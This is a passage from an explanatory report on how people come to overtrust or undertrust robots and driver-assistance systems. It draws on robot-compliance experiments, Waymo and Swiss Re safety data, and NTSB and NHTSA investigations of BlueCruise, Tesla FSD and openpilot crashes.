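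The record may also not hold in other places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare situations into real problems. For example, a fleet of 100 cars will encounter wet concrete, which a fleet of ten might never do.

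Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about estimating crash rates. But a single failure can still be important evidence about process, because every car with the same software may share the defect, whereas one human driver hitting a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to hit one. Koopman's 2023 slides attribute one robotaxi's collision with the back of a city bus to a software defect of this kind.

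### What can a user know about how it works?

Knowing how a machine works can replace a lot of experience with it. Someone who knows which signal opens a robot's gripper can predict that a knock from below will make it release the cup, even if they have never seen it happen.

A controller that has learned from data seldom comes with a rule like that. Its behaviour depends on very many numerical settings, which even its engineers may be unable to summarise. A lay user can still find out what the machine senses, where its makers intend it to work and what it does when it can't continue. Those facts help, but an update can make them out of date. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gap between the user's expectations and the robot's abilities can open in both directions. The software may improve while the user still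 pictures the robot from the first demonstration, or the hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes the user more confident.

Software updates also weaken the evidence from performance. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so each version drives 20 million miles. If no serious injury occurs in those miles, the 3/n rule excludes rates above 0.15 per million miles, which is just enough to show that the version has a lower rate than human drivers, at 0.21. The same comparison for deaths would take more than ten times the distance. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. Pooling makes sense if the new version resembles the old ones, which passengers have to rely on someone else to judge.

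### Good intentions and outside checks

Purpose is the easiest ground for a lay user to understand, and it is most useful when it makes the limits of the evidence clear. For instance, Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few miles on motorways. A passenger on a motorway is therefore relying on a machine whose published record comes from other kinds of road.

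Purpose is a weaker ground for trust because it is evidence only of good intentions. A company can want its robot to be gentle and still build one that drops cups. Pagliarani and colleagues also note that commercial incentives reward adoption and perceived capability. A manufacturer may therefore gain when customers trust its robot more than its performance warrants.

Most people solve this problem elsewhere in life by trusting institutions. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the profession's training and regulation, without checking any particular engineer's work. The equivalents for a machine are independent testing, certification, safety cases and legal liability.

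A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its safety case, Waymo sets acceptance criteria for possible hazards and checks each new release against them before it carries passengers. Crash data later show whether the process worked. The safety case is the only one of Waymo's arguments that can cover software with no driving record. But it is Waymo's assessment of its own product, and critics dispute its goal. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* calls "absence of unreasonable risk" too narrow a goal because the public expects careful and competent driving, and a reckless car may have avoided crashes so far only by luck.

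Certification adds an outsider's judgment, but it is only as useful as the standard applied. For instance, a certificate of SAE Level 4 would not show that a car rarely crashes. Koopman complained in 2023 that robotaxi companies did not even conform to their own industry's safety standards.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to find faults early, and it produces a record of insurance claims. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. But compensation comes only after somebody has been hurt, and people injured in a crash that a robotaxi caused without touching anyone may struggle to claim it.

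Jacovi and colleagues' test applies to institutions as well as machines. Trust in a certificate is warranted if a worse machine would have failed to get one. The history of Cruise, another American robotaxi company, is mixed evidence that institutions meet this test. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. The institutions responsible for the car visibly reacted to the failure, but they had already allowed it onto public streets.

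### Safety, intelligibility and alignment

For robots that work within reach of people, Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a claim of trustworthiness needs three kinds of evidence, each tied to particular users, tasks and conditions.

The first is safety, which means keeping physical risk within limits that suit the person and the task. For contact, they define a margin

ρ = 1 − F/F_max

where F is the force of the contact and F_max the most that this person can safely take in this situation. If the limit were 50 newtons, a push of 40 would leave a margin of 0.2, and one of 60 would give −0.2, a violation. The robot has to choose its movement before it knows what the force will be, so it predicts a range of outcomes. It goes ahead only if the margin would stay positive in all but a small, agreed fraction of them, and otherwise uses its fallback. Testers then check the prediction. If the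 agreed fraction is 1% and the real margin falls below the predicted bound in 5% of trials, the robot is overconfident.

Behavioural intelligibility covers legibility (whether people can infer the robot's goal from its movement) and predictability (whether it moves as they would expect). A robot arm may carry a cup perfectly and still leave a patient unsure whether it is about to hand the cup over or put it down. Pagliarani and colleagues hold that a robot that needs constant watching isn't trustworthy, however capable it is.

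Perceptual alignment is the match between what people think a robot can do and what it can do. Testers ask users to estimate a measure such as the robot's success rate, then subtract the measured value from the estimate. An owner who expects 90% of handovers to succeed when 60% do would score +30 points. Testers need to report overestimates and underestimates separately, because averaging them could hide both. They also record how often people intervene or pull away, because reliance can differ from trust.

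Pagliarani and colleagues consider a humanoid with soft arms that hands water to an elderly hospital patient. In their example, the designers set separate force limits for patients, visitors and staff, and apply the strictest when the robot can't tell who is in front of it. Softer arms would reduce the force of a collision but might not support a full cup. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore advise designers to reassess all three kinds of evidence after every change, and to report them as a profile, because an unsafe robot could raise a single combined score by being easy to read.

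The framework avoids part of the difficulty with learned controllers, because users need not understand the algorithm if the movement it produces is regular enough to anticipate. Perceptual alignment calls for robots to make differences in capability visible, which users need if their trust is to be warranted. But it offers little guidance on the machine's purpose and leaves accountability to other work. It is also still a proposal, and its measures are presented as candidates that need validation across users and tasks.

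### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers would reject most of this vocabulary. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from relying on them. Failed trust can leave a person betrayed, while failed reliance leaves them only disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his daily habits, might have been disappointed if he slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them. In 2020, Mark Ryan applied a similar distinction to AI, arguing that people can rely on an AI but not trust it, because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible for its actions.

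One reply is that "trust" covers two things. Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 distinguished expecting technically competent performance from expecting someone to honour a moral duty to put another person's interests first. Baier's idea of betrayal applies to the second. The owner of a tea-carrying robot needs only the first expectation, which can be too strong or too weak whether or not the robot has goodwill. Calling that expectation "reliance" would also leave no separate word for the act of relying on the robot. The person with the broken wrist, for example, relies on a clumsy robot but expects little of it.

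The objection does have force for purpose. Lee and See link purpose to benevolence, and a machine has no benevolence. Any benevolence belongs to the people who designed the machine, sell it and decide when to recall it. They can betray a customer, such as by hiding a known fault, and an owner who thinks of the machine as caring may forget to ask about the people behind it.

### Which physical tasks are well defined enough?

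Benk and Sokol would reserve calibration for well-defined problems. They say it requires that someone can tell whether the machine's output was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the goals, options and possible consequences are all known in advance. Decision theorists call such problems small worlds and all others large worlds.

A robot isn't in a large world just because its failure rate is unknown. If the home robot's handover rate is known to be 60%, its owner faces what Benk and Sokol call risk. If the owner has just brought the robot home and doesn't know the rate, they face ambiguity, which testing can reduce as the 3/n rule describes. Benk and Sokol reserve "uncertainty" for cases where no test could supply the missing information, for example because nobody can list what might happen.

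| Task | Can someone check the result? | Does the standard stay the same? | Are the options and outcomes known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a cup | Yes, at once | Yes | Mostly |
| Driving to an address without a crash | Yes, over many miles | Yes | Mostly |
| Driving considerately | In part | It varies between people | No |
| Helping someone to walk again after an illness | After months | Their aims may change | No |

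The first two tasks come close enough for calibration to be useful. Driving shows how easily a task can fall outside the small world. A crash rate is a clear measure, but *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a low rate of severe harm as only a starting point, and mentions cars that block fire engines. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. A passenger whose trust in a robotaxi matches its crash record might still not know how it would respond to an ambulance.

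The walking assistant can also change the standard by which people judge it. If it fetches everything its owner asks for, the owner may come to want less exercise, and so be more satisfied with a robot that is slowing their recovery. Benk and Sokol warn of this effect in AI that gives advice, and there is no obvious reason for it to be weaker in a machine that does the fetching itself.

Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration just needs better mathematics, and cite a framework that uses statistical decision theory to measure reliance. They answer that the framework works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. Their alternative is to judge a decision by how well people framed it. They admit that, by this standard, the injured hiker's choice would count as a success if the reasoning was sound, and that most people would find this absurd.

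Their argument is a good reason not to ask whether someone's trust in a care robot is calibrated overall, but we can still ask whether their trust in each of its abilities is. A robot that helps a person to walk must also grip an arm without bruising it, detect a fall and stop when told to, and testers can measure each of these. The owner, and perhaps their physiotherapist, should decide whether the robot fetches the newspaper or encourages the owner to get up, and should keep that decision under review.

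## When do people trust robots too much or too little?

In most experiments on overtrust, a robot makes a mistake or an odd request and the researchers count how many people go along with it. That count measures reliance, which is evidence of overtrust only if people complied because they trusted the robot and the robot didn't merit that trust. The three best-known experiments all recorded high compliance in at least some conditions, but leave a lot of doubt about why people complied.

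### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues, reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot's directions during a staged fire, including the half who had seen it perform badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, whose mistakes on the way included entering the wrong room and driving in circles. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come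 in by.

The robot's earlier mistakes made no visible difference, although 13 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13).

Another 16 volunteers saw worse failures. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and the robot pointed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Those three must have been among the 16.

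Following the robot to the back exit may not have been a mistake. Georgia Tech notes that people in real emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know, so a good guide robot would sometimes have to direct them away from the familiar door. A robot that can't find a conference room may also still be able to find the exits, and someone who judged the two abilities separately would be showing functional specificity. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because nothing there looked like a way out, yet most of the people the robot directed to it did not leave the way they had come in.

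Wagner et al. (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 81% of participants agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, object that the question may have been leading. Some volunteers said they had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger, and others thought it was part of the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that some may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish. Many had not noticed the exit sign, and Wagner et al. doubt that "trust" applies to these participants, since they didn't realise they had a choice.

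Simulations gave a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to navigate virtual mazes and let them choose whether to use a robot guide. According to Wagner et al., a single failure cut the number who chose the robot by 50% when participants had to escape in time to "survive", and by 30% when they stood to lose a cash bonus. The comparison is imperfect because nobody was in danger online. But the online participants had to decide explicitly whether to use the robot, while the people in the smoky hallway met one that was already pointing. That difference may explain why only the online participants took the robot's earlier failure into account.

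### The faulty robot and the orange juice

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested 40 people in a University of Hertfordshire research house. Each arrived to have lunch with a friend, but found only the friend's robot at home. The robot worked properly for some visitors, while for others it carried out the wrong command and occasionally drove in the wrong direction. It then asked all the visitors to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a potted plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it gave them.

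Visitors rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as likely to do what it asked. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives overall compliance as 89.4%. This matches 143 of 160 requests (four for each of 40 people), and can't be a share of the 40 people themselves. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that 27 of the 40 poured the juice on the plant. If the 89.4% counts requests, 13 of the 17 refusals concerned the plant. Salem and colleagues found that compliance depended on the kind of task, such as whether its effects were reversible, and pouring juice into soil can't be undone the way putting letters in a bin can. The visitors therefore seem to have paid more attention to the consequences than to the robot's record.

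In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same team analysed the visitors' explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had simply followed instructions, eight mentioned the experiment and six expressed regret. Some compared themselves to the people in Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher who had programmed it. A visitor who thinks a university wouldn't let its robot do real damage is trusting the university, probably with good reason. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to avoid in experiments, because an ethics board is unlikely to approve one that puts people at real risk.

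### The robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) avoided part of this problem by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. In some trials it carried a box of cookies branded as coming from a fictional delivery company, Robot Grub. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers in behind them. The 108 participants encountered the robot alone or in groups.

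| The robot's request | Who met it | Trials in which they helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | Individuals | 4 of 10 |
| To be let in | Individuals | 3 of 16 |
| To be let in | Groups | 10 of 14 |
| To be let in with cookies | Individuals | 16 of 21 |
| To be let in with cookies | Groups | 8 of 10 |

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, so their conclusion depends partly on that definition. People hold doors for humans too. The paper cites an American aviation report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The study didn't have a human stranger ask at the same dormitory doors, so we can't tell whether residents were careless about robots in particular or about letting anyone in. One person let the robot in purely to share the video on Snapchat. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school,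 only one participant asked whether the robot had card access. It didn't answer, and the participant's group let it in anyway.

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. Someone who suspects a bomb doesn't trust the robot in any ordinary sense, so these cases aren't clear evidence of overtrust. Some of these people may have thought of bombs only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents assumed somebody else would deal with the threat. Trust may still have played a part, because people who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). But they rated their trust after meeting the robot, so having helped may have influenced their ratings.

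### When people refuse

Washburn and colleagues tried to reproduce this kind of compliance in 2022 with a delivery robot in a university library. Students followed it to three delivery points, the last of which was an emergency exit. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. This is weaker evidence against overtrust than it seems, because the robot only beeped and the students didn't know what they were supposed to do. When it nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

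The study is more informative about attention. At another stop, only half the participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and none did when the robot was more engaging. The volunteers in the staged fire may have missed the exit sign for the same reason. Washburn and colleagues also cite an old finding that people who agree to a small request, such as joining a study, become more likely to agree to a bigger one.

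A designer needs to know why someone follows a robot, because each reason calls for a different remedy. Publishing the robot's error rate might help someone who overestimates the robot, but would do nothing for someone who is being polite. Someone who hasn't seen the exit needs a more visible exit, or a robot that mentions it. More information from the robot can also increase compliance. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more willing to follow a robot away from the crowd if it explained its directions.

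### Capable robots that people avoid

Undertrust is harder to study, partly because people who avoid robots seldom volunteer for experiments with them. It is also easy to mistake for caution. In 2007 the American military sent three remotely operated armed robots to Iraq, and soldiers refused to take them on patrol. Washburn and colleagues explain that the robots had moved unexpectedly during earlier tests because of a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor. Engineers strengthened the design before the robots were deployed, but the robots kept their bad reputation.

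If the repairs worked, the soldiers went without a useful machine on dangerous patrols. Refusing to use it might still have been right, because one failure that killed a soldier could outweigh the benefit of many successful patrols.

People may also resist a robot because of its role. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They were less willing to accept its help when the researchers presented it as the authority than when they presented it as the assistant of a human in charge. This seems to conflict with Georgia Tech's suggestion that the evacuation robot had become an "authority figure". Perhaps people accept a robot more readily as a fire specialist than as a boss. The Toronto result shows undertrust only if the robot's help was equally good in both roles,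 which seems likely, since only its title had changed.

In the virtual mazes, reliance on the robot halved after one failure. That might be undertrust too, depending on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a good guide robot picks the right exit 90% of the time, a bad one 50%, and a person alone 65%. If half of all such robots are good, someone meeting one should expect it to be right 70% of the time. After one wrong choice, Bayes' theorem lowers the chance that this robot is good to 1 in 6 and its expected success rate to 57%, so the person is right to go alone. If nine robots in ten are good, the same error lowers the expected rate only from 86% to 76%. Someone who then goes alone is undertrusting the robot and lowers their chance of finding the right exit by 11 percentage points.

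The harm from undertrust depends on what people do without the robot. Salem and colleagues give the example of someone who doubts a home robot's competence and so ignores its reminder to take their medicine. At the Harvard dormitories, six of the ten people who met the robot on its way out didn't help it, though letting it out posed much less of a security risk than letting it in. Booth and colleagues think that lone passers-by ignored the plain robot because they couldn't see what it was for. This did no harm in the experiment, but a real delivery robot that couldn't open doors would have been stuck.

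A robot's design can cause the same waste. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot that avoids all contact may stop or back away so often that people can't usefully work with it.

### What people expect before a robot moves

The cookies raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. They gave the robot an apparent purpose, though they were no evidence of who was controlling it or whether it was safe. Almost everyone who saw the box said the robot was delivering cookies, while people who met it without the box often said they couldn't work out its intentions. The sign on the evacuation robot may have had a similar effect, since several people who followed that robot said the sign had made it seem legitimate.

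A robot's body also affects what people expect of it. Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of two robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply and why. The robots were TIAGo, which has a partly human form, and a Turtlebot, which is a box on wheels.

| Instruction | Would obey TIAGo | Would obey the Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the fire assembly point | 93% | 79% |
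| Put your identity document on my back | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug that broken robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

In the fire video, participants liked TIAGo's broad shoulders, which made it look like a guide or a police officer. When the robot asked for their documents, some preferred the Turtlebot because it was small and "cute". People seem to have judged whether the robot's body suited the job, so looking more human didn't simply increase compliance. But they were only saying what they would do after watching each video once, and they might act differently in a real corridor.

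The voice had to suit the job too. An automated voice worked well for the fire because it sounded like an announcement on the London Underground, but people wanted a friendlier tone when a robot asked for their documents. One participant was disturbed to hear something clearly non-human refer to "my back". Some participants also filled gaps in the story with their own details, or drew on things they had seen in the media. Fiction can therefore influence people's trust before they have met a robot.

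Other physical features can be just as misleading. Some studies reviewed in *A Matter of Height* (2025) found that people trusted taller robots more and complied with them more, though the results are mixed. In an experiment on automated cars that Booth and colleagues cite, people expected a car to drive more competently the more human features it had. A robot that looks soft can seem gentle, but Pagliarani and colleagues point out that it can still hit someone hard if it moves fast or releases energy stored in its elastic parts. Trust based on such features is unwarranted, since a worse robot could have them too.

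A robot's performance matters more than its looks, at least for the trust that people report. Washburn and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which performance was the most important influence on trust. This makes the results from the staged fire and the faulty home robot more puzzling, because people noticed the errors and complied anyway. One possible explanation is that errors lower trust, as the Hertfordshire ratings showed, but the situation determines whether lower trust changes what people do.

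### The case for and against expressive robots

An expressive robot uses gaze, gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice in ways that people recognise from each other. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue for designing robots this way in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. People already interpret faces and gestures without effort, so a robot that uses them can show what it is about to do without a long spoken explanation. Mazzola and colleagues cite evidence that people often find humanoid robots easier to understand, and that non-verbal communication makes social robots seem safer and more likeable. Comfort also has practical value, because a patient who flinches whenever a robot approaches will get little help from it.

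People may like a robot for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Salem and colleagues describe their earlier finding that a humanoid robot seemed more likeable when it occasionally made the wrong gesture, although the mistakes made it less predictable. Liking a robot can also make people less truthful when they tell its makers how it performed. In Digital Trends' *Fascinating new study explores the complex psychology of why humans feel empathy*, a participant who had made an omelette with a robot called BERT was willing to lie to avoid hurting its feelings. This is one person's reaction, but a company that relied on such answers would overestimate its robot. Children may be even more easily influenced. Digital Trends also reports a 2018 experiment in which 43 children aged seven to nine compared the lengths of lines and often repeated the wrong answers that three robots had given.

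The most detailed recent test is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues. They used the robot Pepper, with and without social gestures, and measured people's choices, questionnaire answers, brain activity and levels of the hormone oxytocin in saliva. Errors reduced both trust and reliance whether or not the robot gestured, so expressiveness didn't make up for poor performance. Exploratory analyses suggested that it made the problem worse, because people reacted to the expressive robot's mistakes more as they would to a person letting them down. On Robohub, the researchers explain that people see a motionless robot's error as mechanical but judge the same error by an animated robot as they would judge a person's.

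That extra penalty needs confirmation. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet tested whether the hormonal response appears in women, in mixed groups, in other cultures or with other robots, and that their study's sensor reached only the front of the brain. If the penalty is real, expressive design could make people trust a robot too much before its first error and too little after it.

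Mazzola and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that a robot's social skills can lead to blind trust unless its makers also invest in making it transparent. Some expressive behaviour makes a robot both sociable and transparent. If a robot always looks at the cup it is about to pick up, people can use its gaze to predict its next movement. A permanent smile is pleasant, but people can't tell from it whether the robot has a secure grip.

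### Home robots and their hidden operators

Pagliarani and colleagues report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and they name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies now developing robots for spaces built around people. Hardly anyone would expect a Roomba, which is a low disc, to carry tea, but a humanoid's arms and hands suggest that it can do whatever people do with theirs. A film of a humanoid folding a towel shows only that it folded that towel once. A buyer would also need to know how often it succeeds with other towels in other homes, and whether it can do anything else.

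They would also need to know who was controlling it. Researchers steered the robots remotely in the staged fire, at the dormitory and in the library, which is hard for outsiders to detect. Of the 87 people at Harvard whose opinion Booth and colleagues recorded, 49 wrongly believed that the robot was acting by itself. This belief had no significant effect on whether people helped the robot, but those who suspected an operator were more likely to talk to it (61% compared with 33%).

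Remote help is a sensible fallback for a home robot, but it makes trust harder to calibrate. Suppose the robot's software completes 60% of chores unaided, and remote operators rescue three-quarters of the rest. The owner sees 90% of chores succeed (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75). Expecting 90% success is right for the robot and its operators together, but 30 points too high whenever the connection fails or no operator is free. The owner may not know that the software alone has a 60% success rate. If they don't know about the operators, they also can't decide sensibly whether to let the robot into a bedroom, because someone elsewhere might be looking through its cameras.

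A manufacturer could report the two success rates and how often people take over. There is some evidence that such openness helps, though a manufacturer might fear that it would put customers off. In a simulated healthcare experiment that Booth and colleagues cite, "patients" trusted remotely operated robots more when they could see the operators. A light on the robot that came on whenever a person took control would also let owners see which chores it could do alone.

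## What has happened when drivers supervise cars that steer themselves?

Driver assistance is the largest field test so far of how people trust a machine that acts. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to supervise it throughout. Among 2023 models from carmakers that account for 80% of America's passenger vehicles, 54% could keep themselves centred in a lane, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to make them.)

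### How drivers stop watching

When a driver looks away, the car usually holds its lane, and the driver learns from experience that it can manage a straight road with light traffic. The NTSB points out that this experience may lead drivers to disengage, although the automation will eventually fail. Drivers may be right about how the car handles the roads they know and still not know which situation will cause it to fail.

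Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed this process by lending cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten of them drove a Volvo that steered as well as controlling its speed. By the end, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is a small sample, but following the same people over time makes the effect of experience easier to see.

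The NTSB cites other studies that compare driver assistance with manual driving on real roads. When the car was steering, drivers handled phones and other devices more and looked away from the road for longer. Some of this difference may arise because people tend to switch the automation on when driving is easy. But in other research the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with one manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. Better steering can therefore make supervision worse, as in the earlier example of the machine that failed less often but did more harm.

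Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, also of the insurance institute, surveyed roughly 600 owners of cars from three manufacturers on what they thought their systems could do. Owners in all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while using the system, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The NTSB reports that the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. None of the cars was self-driving, so this comfort is fairly direct evidence of overtrust. Owners who felt more comfortable also reported doing more non-driving activities.

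### Losing track of what the car is doing

Drivers can also be wrong about what the automation is doing at a given moment, which researchers call mode confusion. They have many chances to make this mistake with Ford's BlueCruise, which has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Either can run with or without automatic emergency braking, and with or without a function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, for a total of eight combinations. If a driver accelerates past 80 mph in the hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to the hands-on mode. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode, but the driver has to look at it to know which one is on.

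A 2026 crash shows why it matters which mode a car was in, and how hard that can be to find out. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's driver assistance for years. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he bent over to pick up his phone because he wrongly assumed that the system was on. The car veered into the oncoming lane, and the crash left him with broken bones and a concussion. But TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Says Tesla Was on Autopilot When He Crashed* (2026) reports that he said Autopilot was on when he took his eyes off the road.

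If the system was off, this was mode confusion, and a clearer display or a warning when the automation disengages might have helped. If it was on, the driver had stopped supervising it, and he would have learned nothing new from a clearer display. Either way, his trust in the system made looking away seem safe, and he said he had "zero worries" at 20 mph on Autopilot.

In Katy, Texas, a Tesla left a residential street in June and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reports that investigators recovered data from the car showing that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling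 at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

These preliminary findings support Tesla's position that the driver caused the crash, but they don't establish what he believed. He might have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, not understood that pressing it would override the automation, or given the police a convenient explanation. Counting this as a case of excessive trust in FSD would mean relying on the driver's word, since the pedal data give no reason to think he was waiting for the car to save him.

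### Stopped cars and blinded cameras

The two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated are better evidence of overtrust, because investigators could reconstruct what the drivers were doing. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit two stationary cars in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the crash. In both cases, a driver just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles.

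Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling at more than 65 mph. It did this because, at long range, the system could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in front of other traffic. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control isn't a collision avoidance system, but the NTSB found that the manual doesn't mention this limitation. Ford said it wouldn't expect the separate emergency braking system to respond reliably in such conditions either.

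A driver could follow moving traffic with BlueCruise for months and see it slow down correctly every time. That is good evidence of how it handles moving cars, but almost no evidence of how it handles stopped ones. To trust the two functions differently, the driver would need to know that they differ, which can't be seen from the driver's seat and isn't in the manual. Still, the NTSB attributes both crashes to drivers who failed to respond because of distraction and overreliance, and in Philadelphia also alcohol, rather than to unfamiliarity with the system.

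Ford stressed that alcohol was involved and promised to seriously consider the recommendations, Shepardson reports. According to ArcaMax, Ford also said that BlueCruise doesn't work above 80 mph and that emergency braking comes back on whenever the car restarts. The 80 mph limit applies only to the hands-free mode, and the hands-required mode works up to 113 mph. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, had three BlueCruise investigations of its own pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

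NHTSA is also investigating crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles by cars using a $999 device from comma.ai. Owners fit the device to their cars, and it runs openpilot, free software that controls steering and speed. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the investigation opened on 21 September and covers about 30,000 devices. In all five crashes, the car hit a vehicle in its own lane. Three people died and 11 others were injured. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles, but it has reached no final conclusion.

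Since 2021 Tesla has moved from combining cameras with radar to using cameras alone, which glare, fog or dust can blind. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether FSD detects this loss of visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond. The investigation began in October 2024, and in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. It covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

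NHTSA was investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, and, according to Just Auto, was looking at six more. Tesla's analysis indicated that a software update might have affected three of the nine if it had been installed beforehand. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla in July, suggests that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. These are separate mistakes. A driver who knows they are in charge can still overtrust cameras that have just been blinded, and will find it hard to lower their trust in time unless the car warns them.

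Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the four-year inquiry in July because the demonstrated hazard was low. Ford tried to avoid this kind of false alarm with its 65 mph rule, so a manufacturer may reduce unnecessary braking by accepting more risk that the car won't brake when it should, or the reverse.

### Why crash reports can't measure overtrust

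Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next highest manufacturer reported 99, and nine reported fewer than ten each. These figures depend heavily on how companies find out about crashes, so they don't show that Tesla's drivers are the most complacent.

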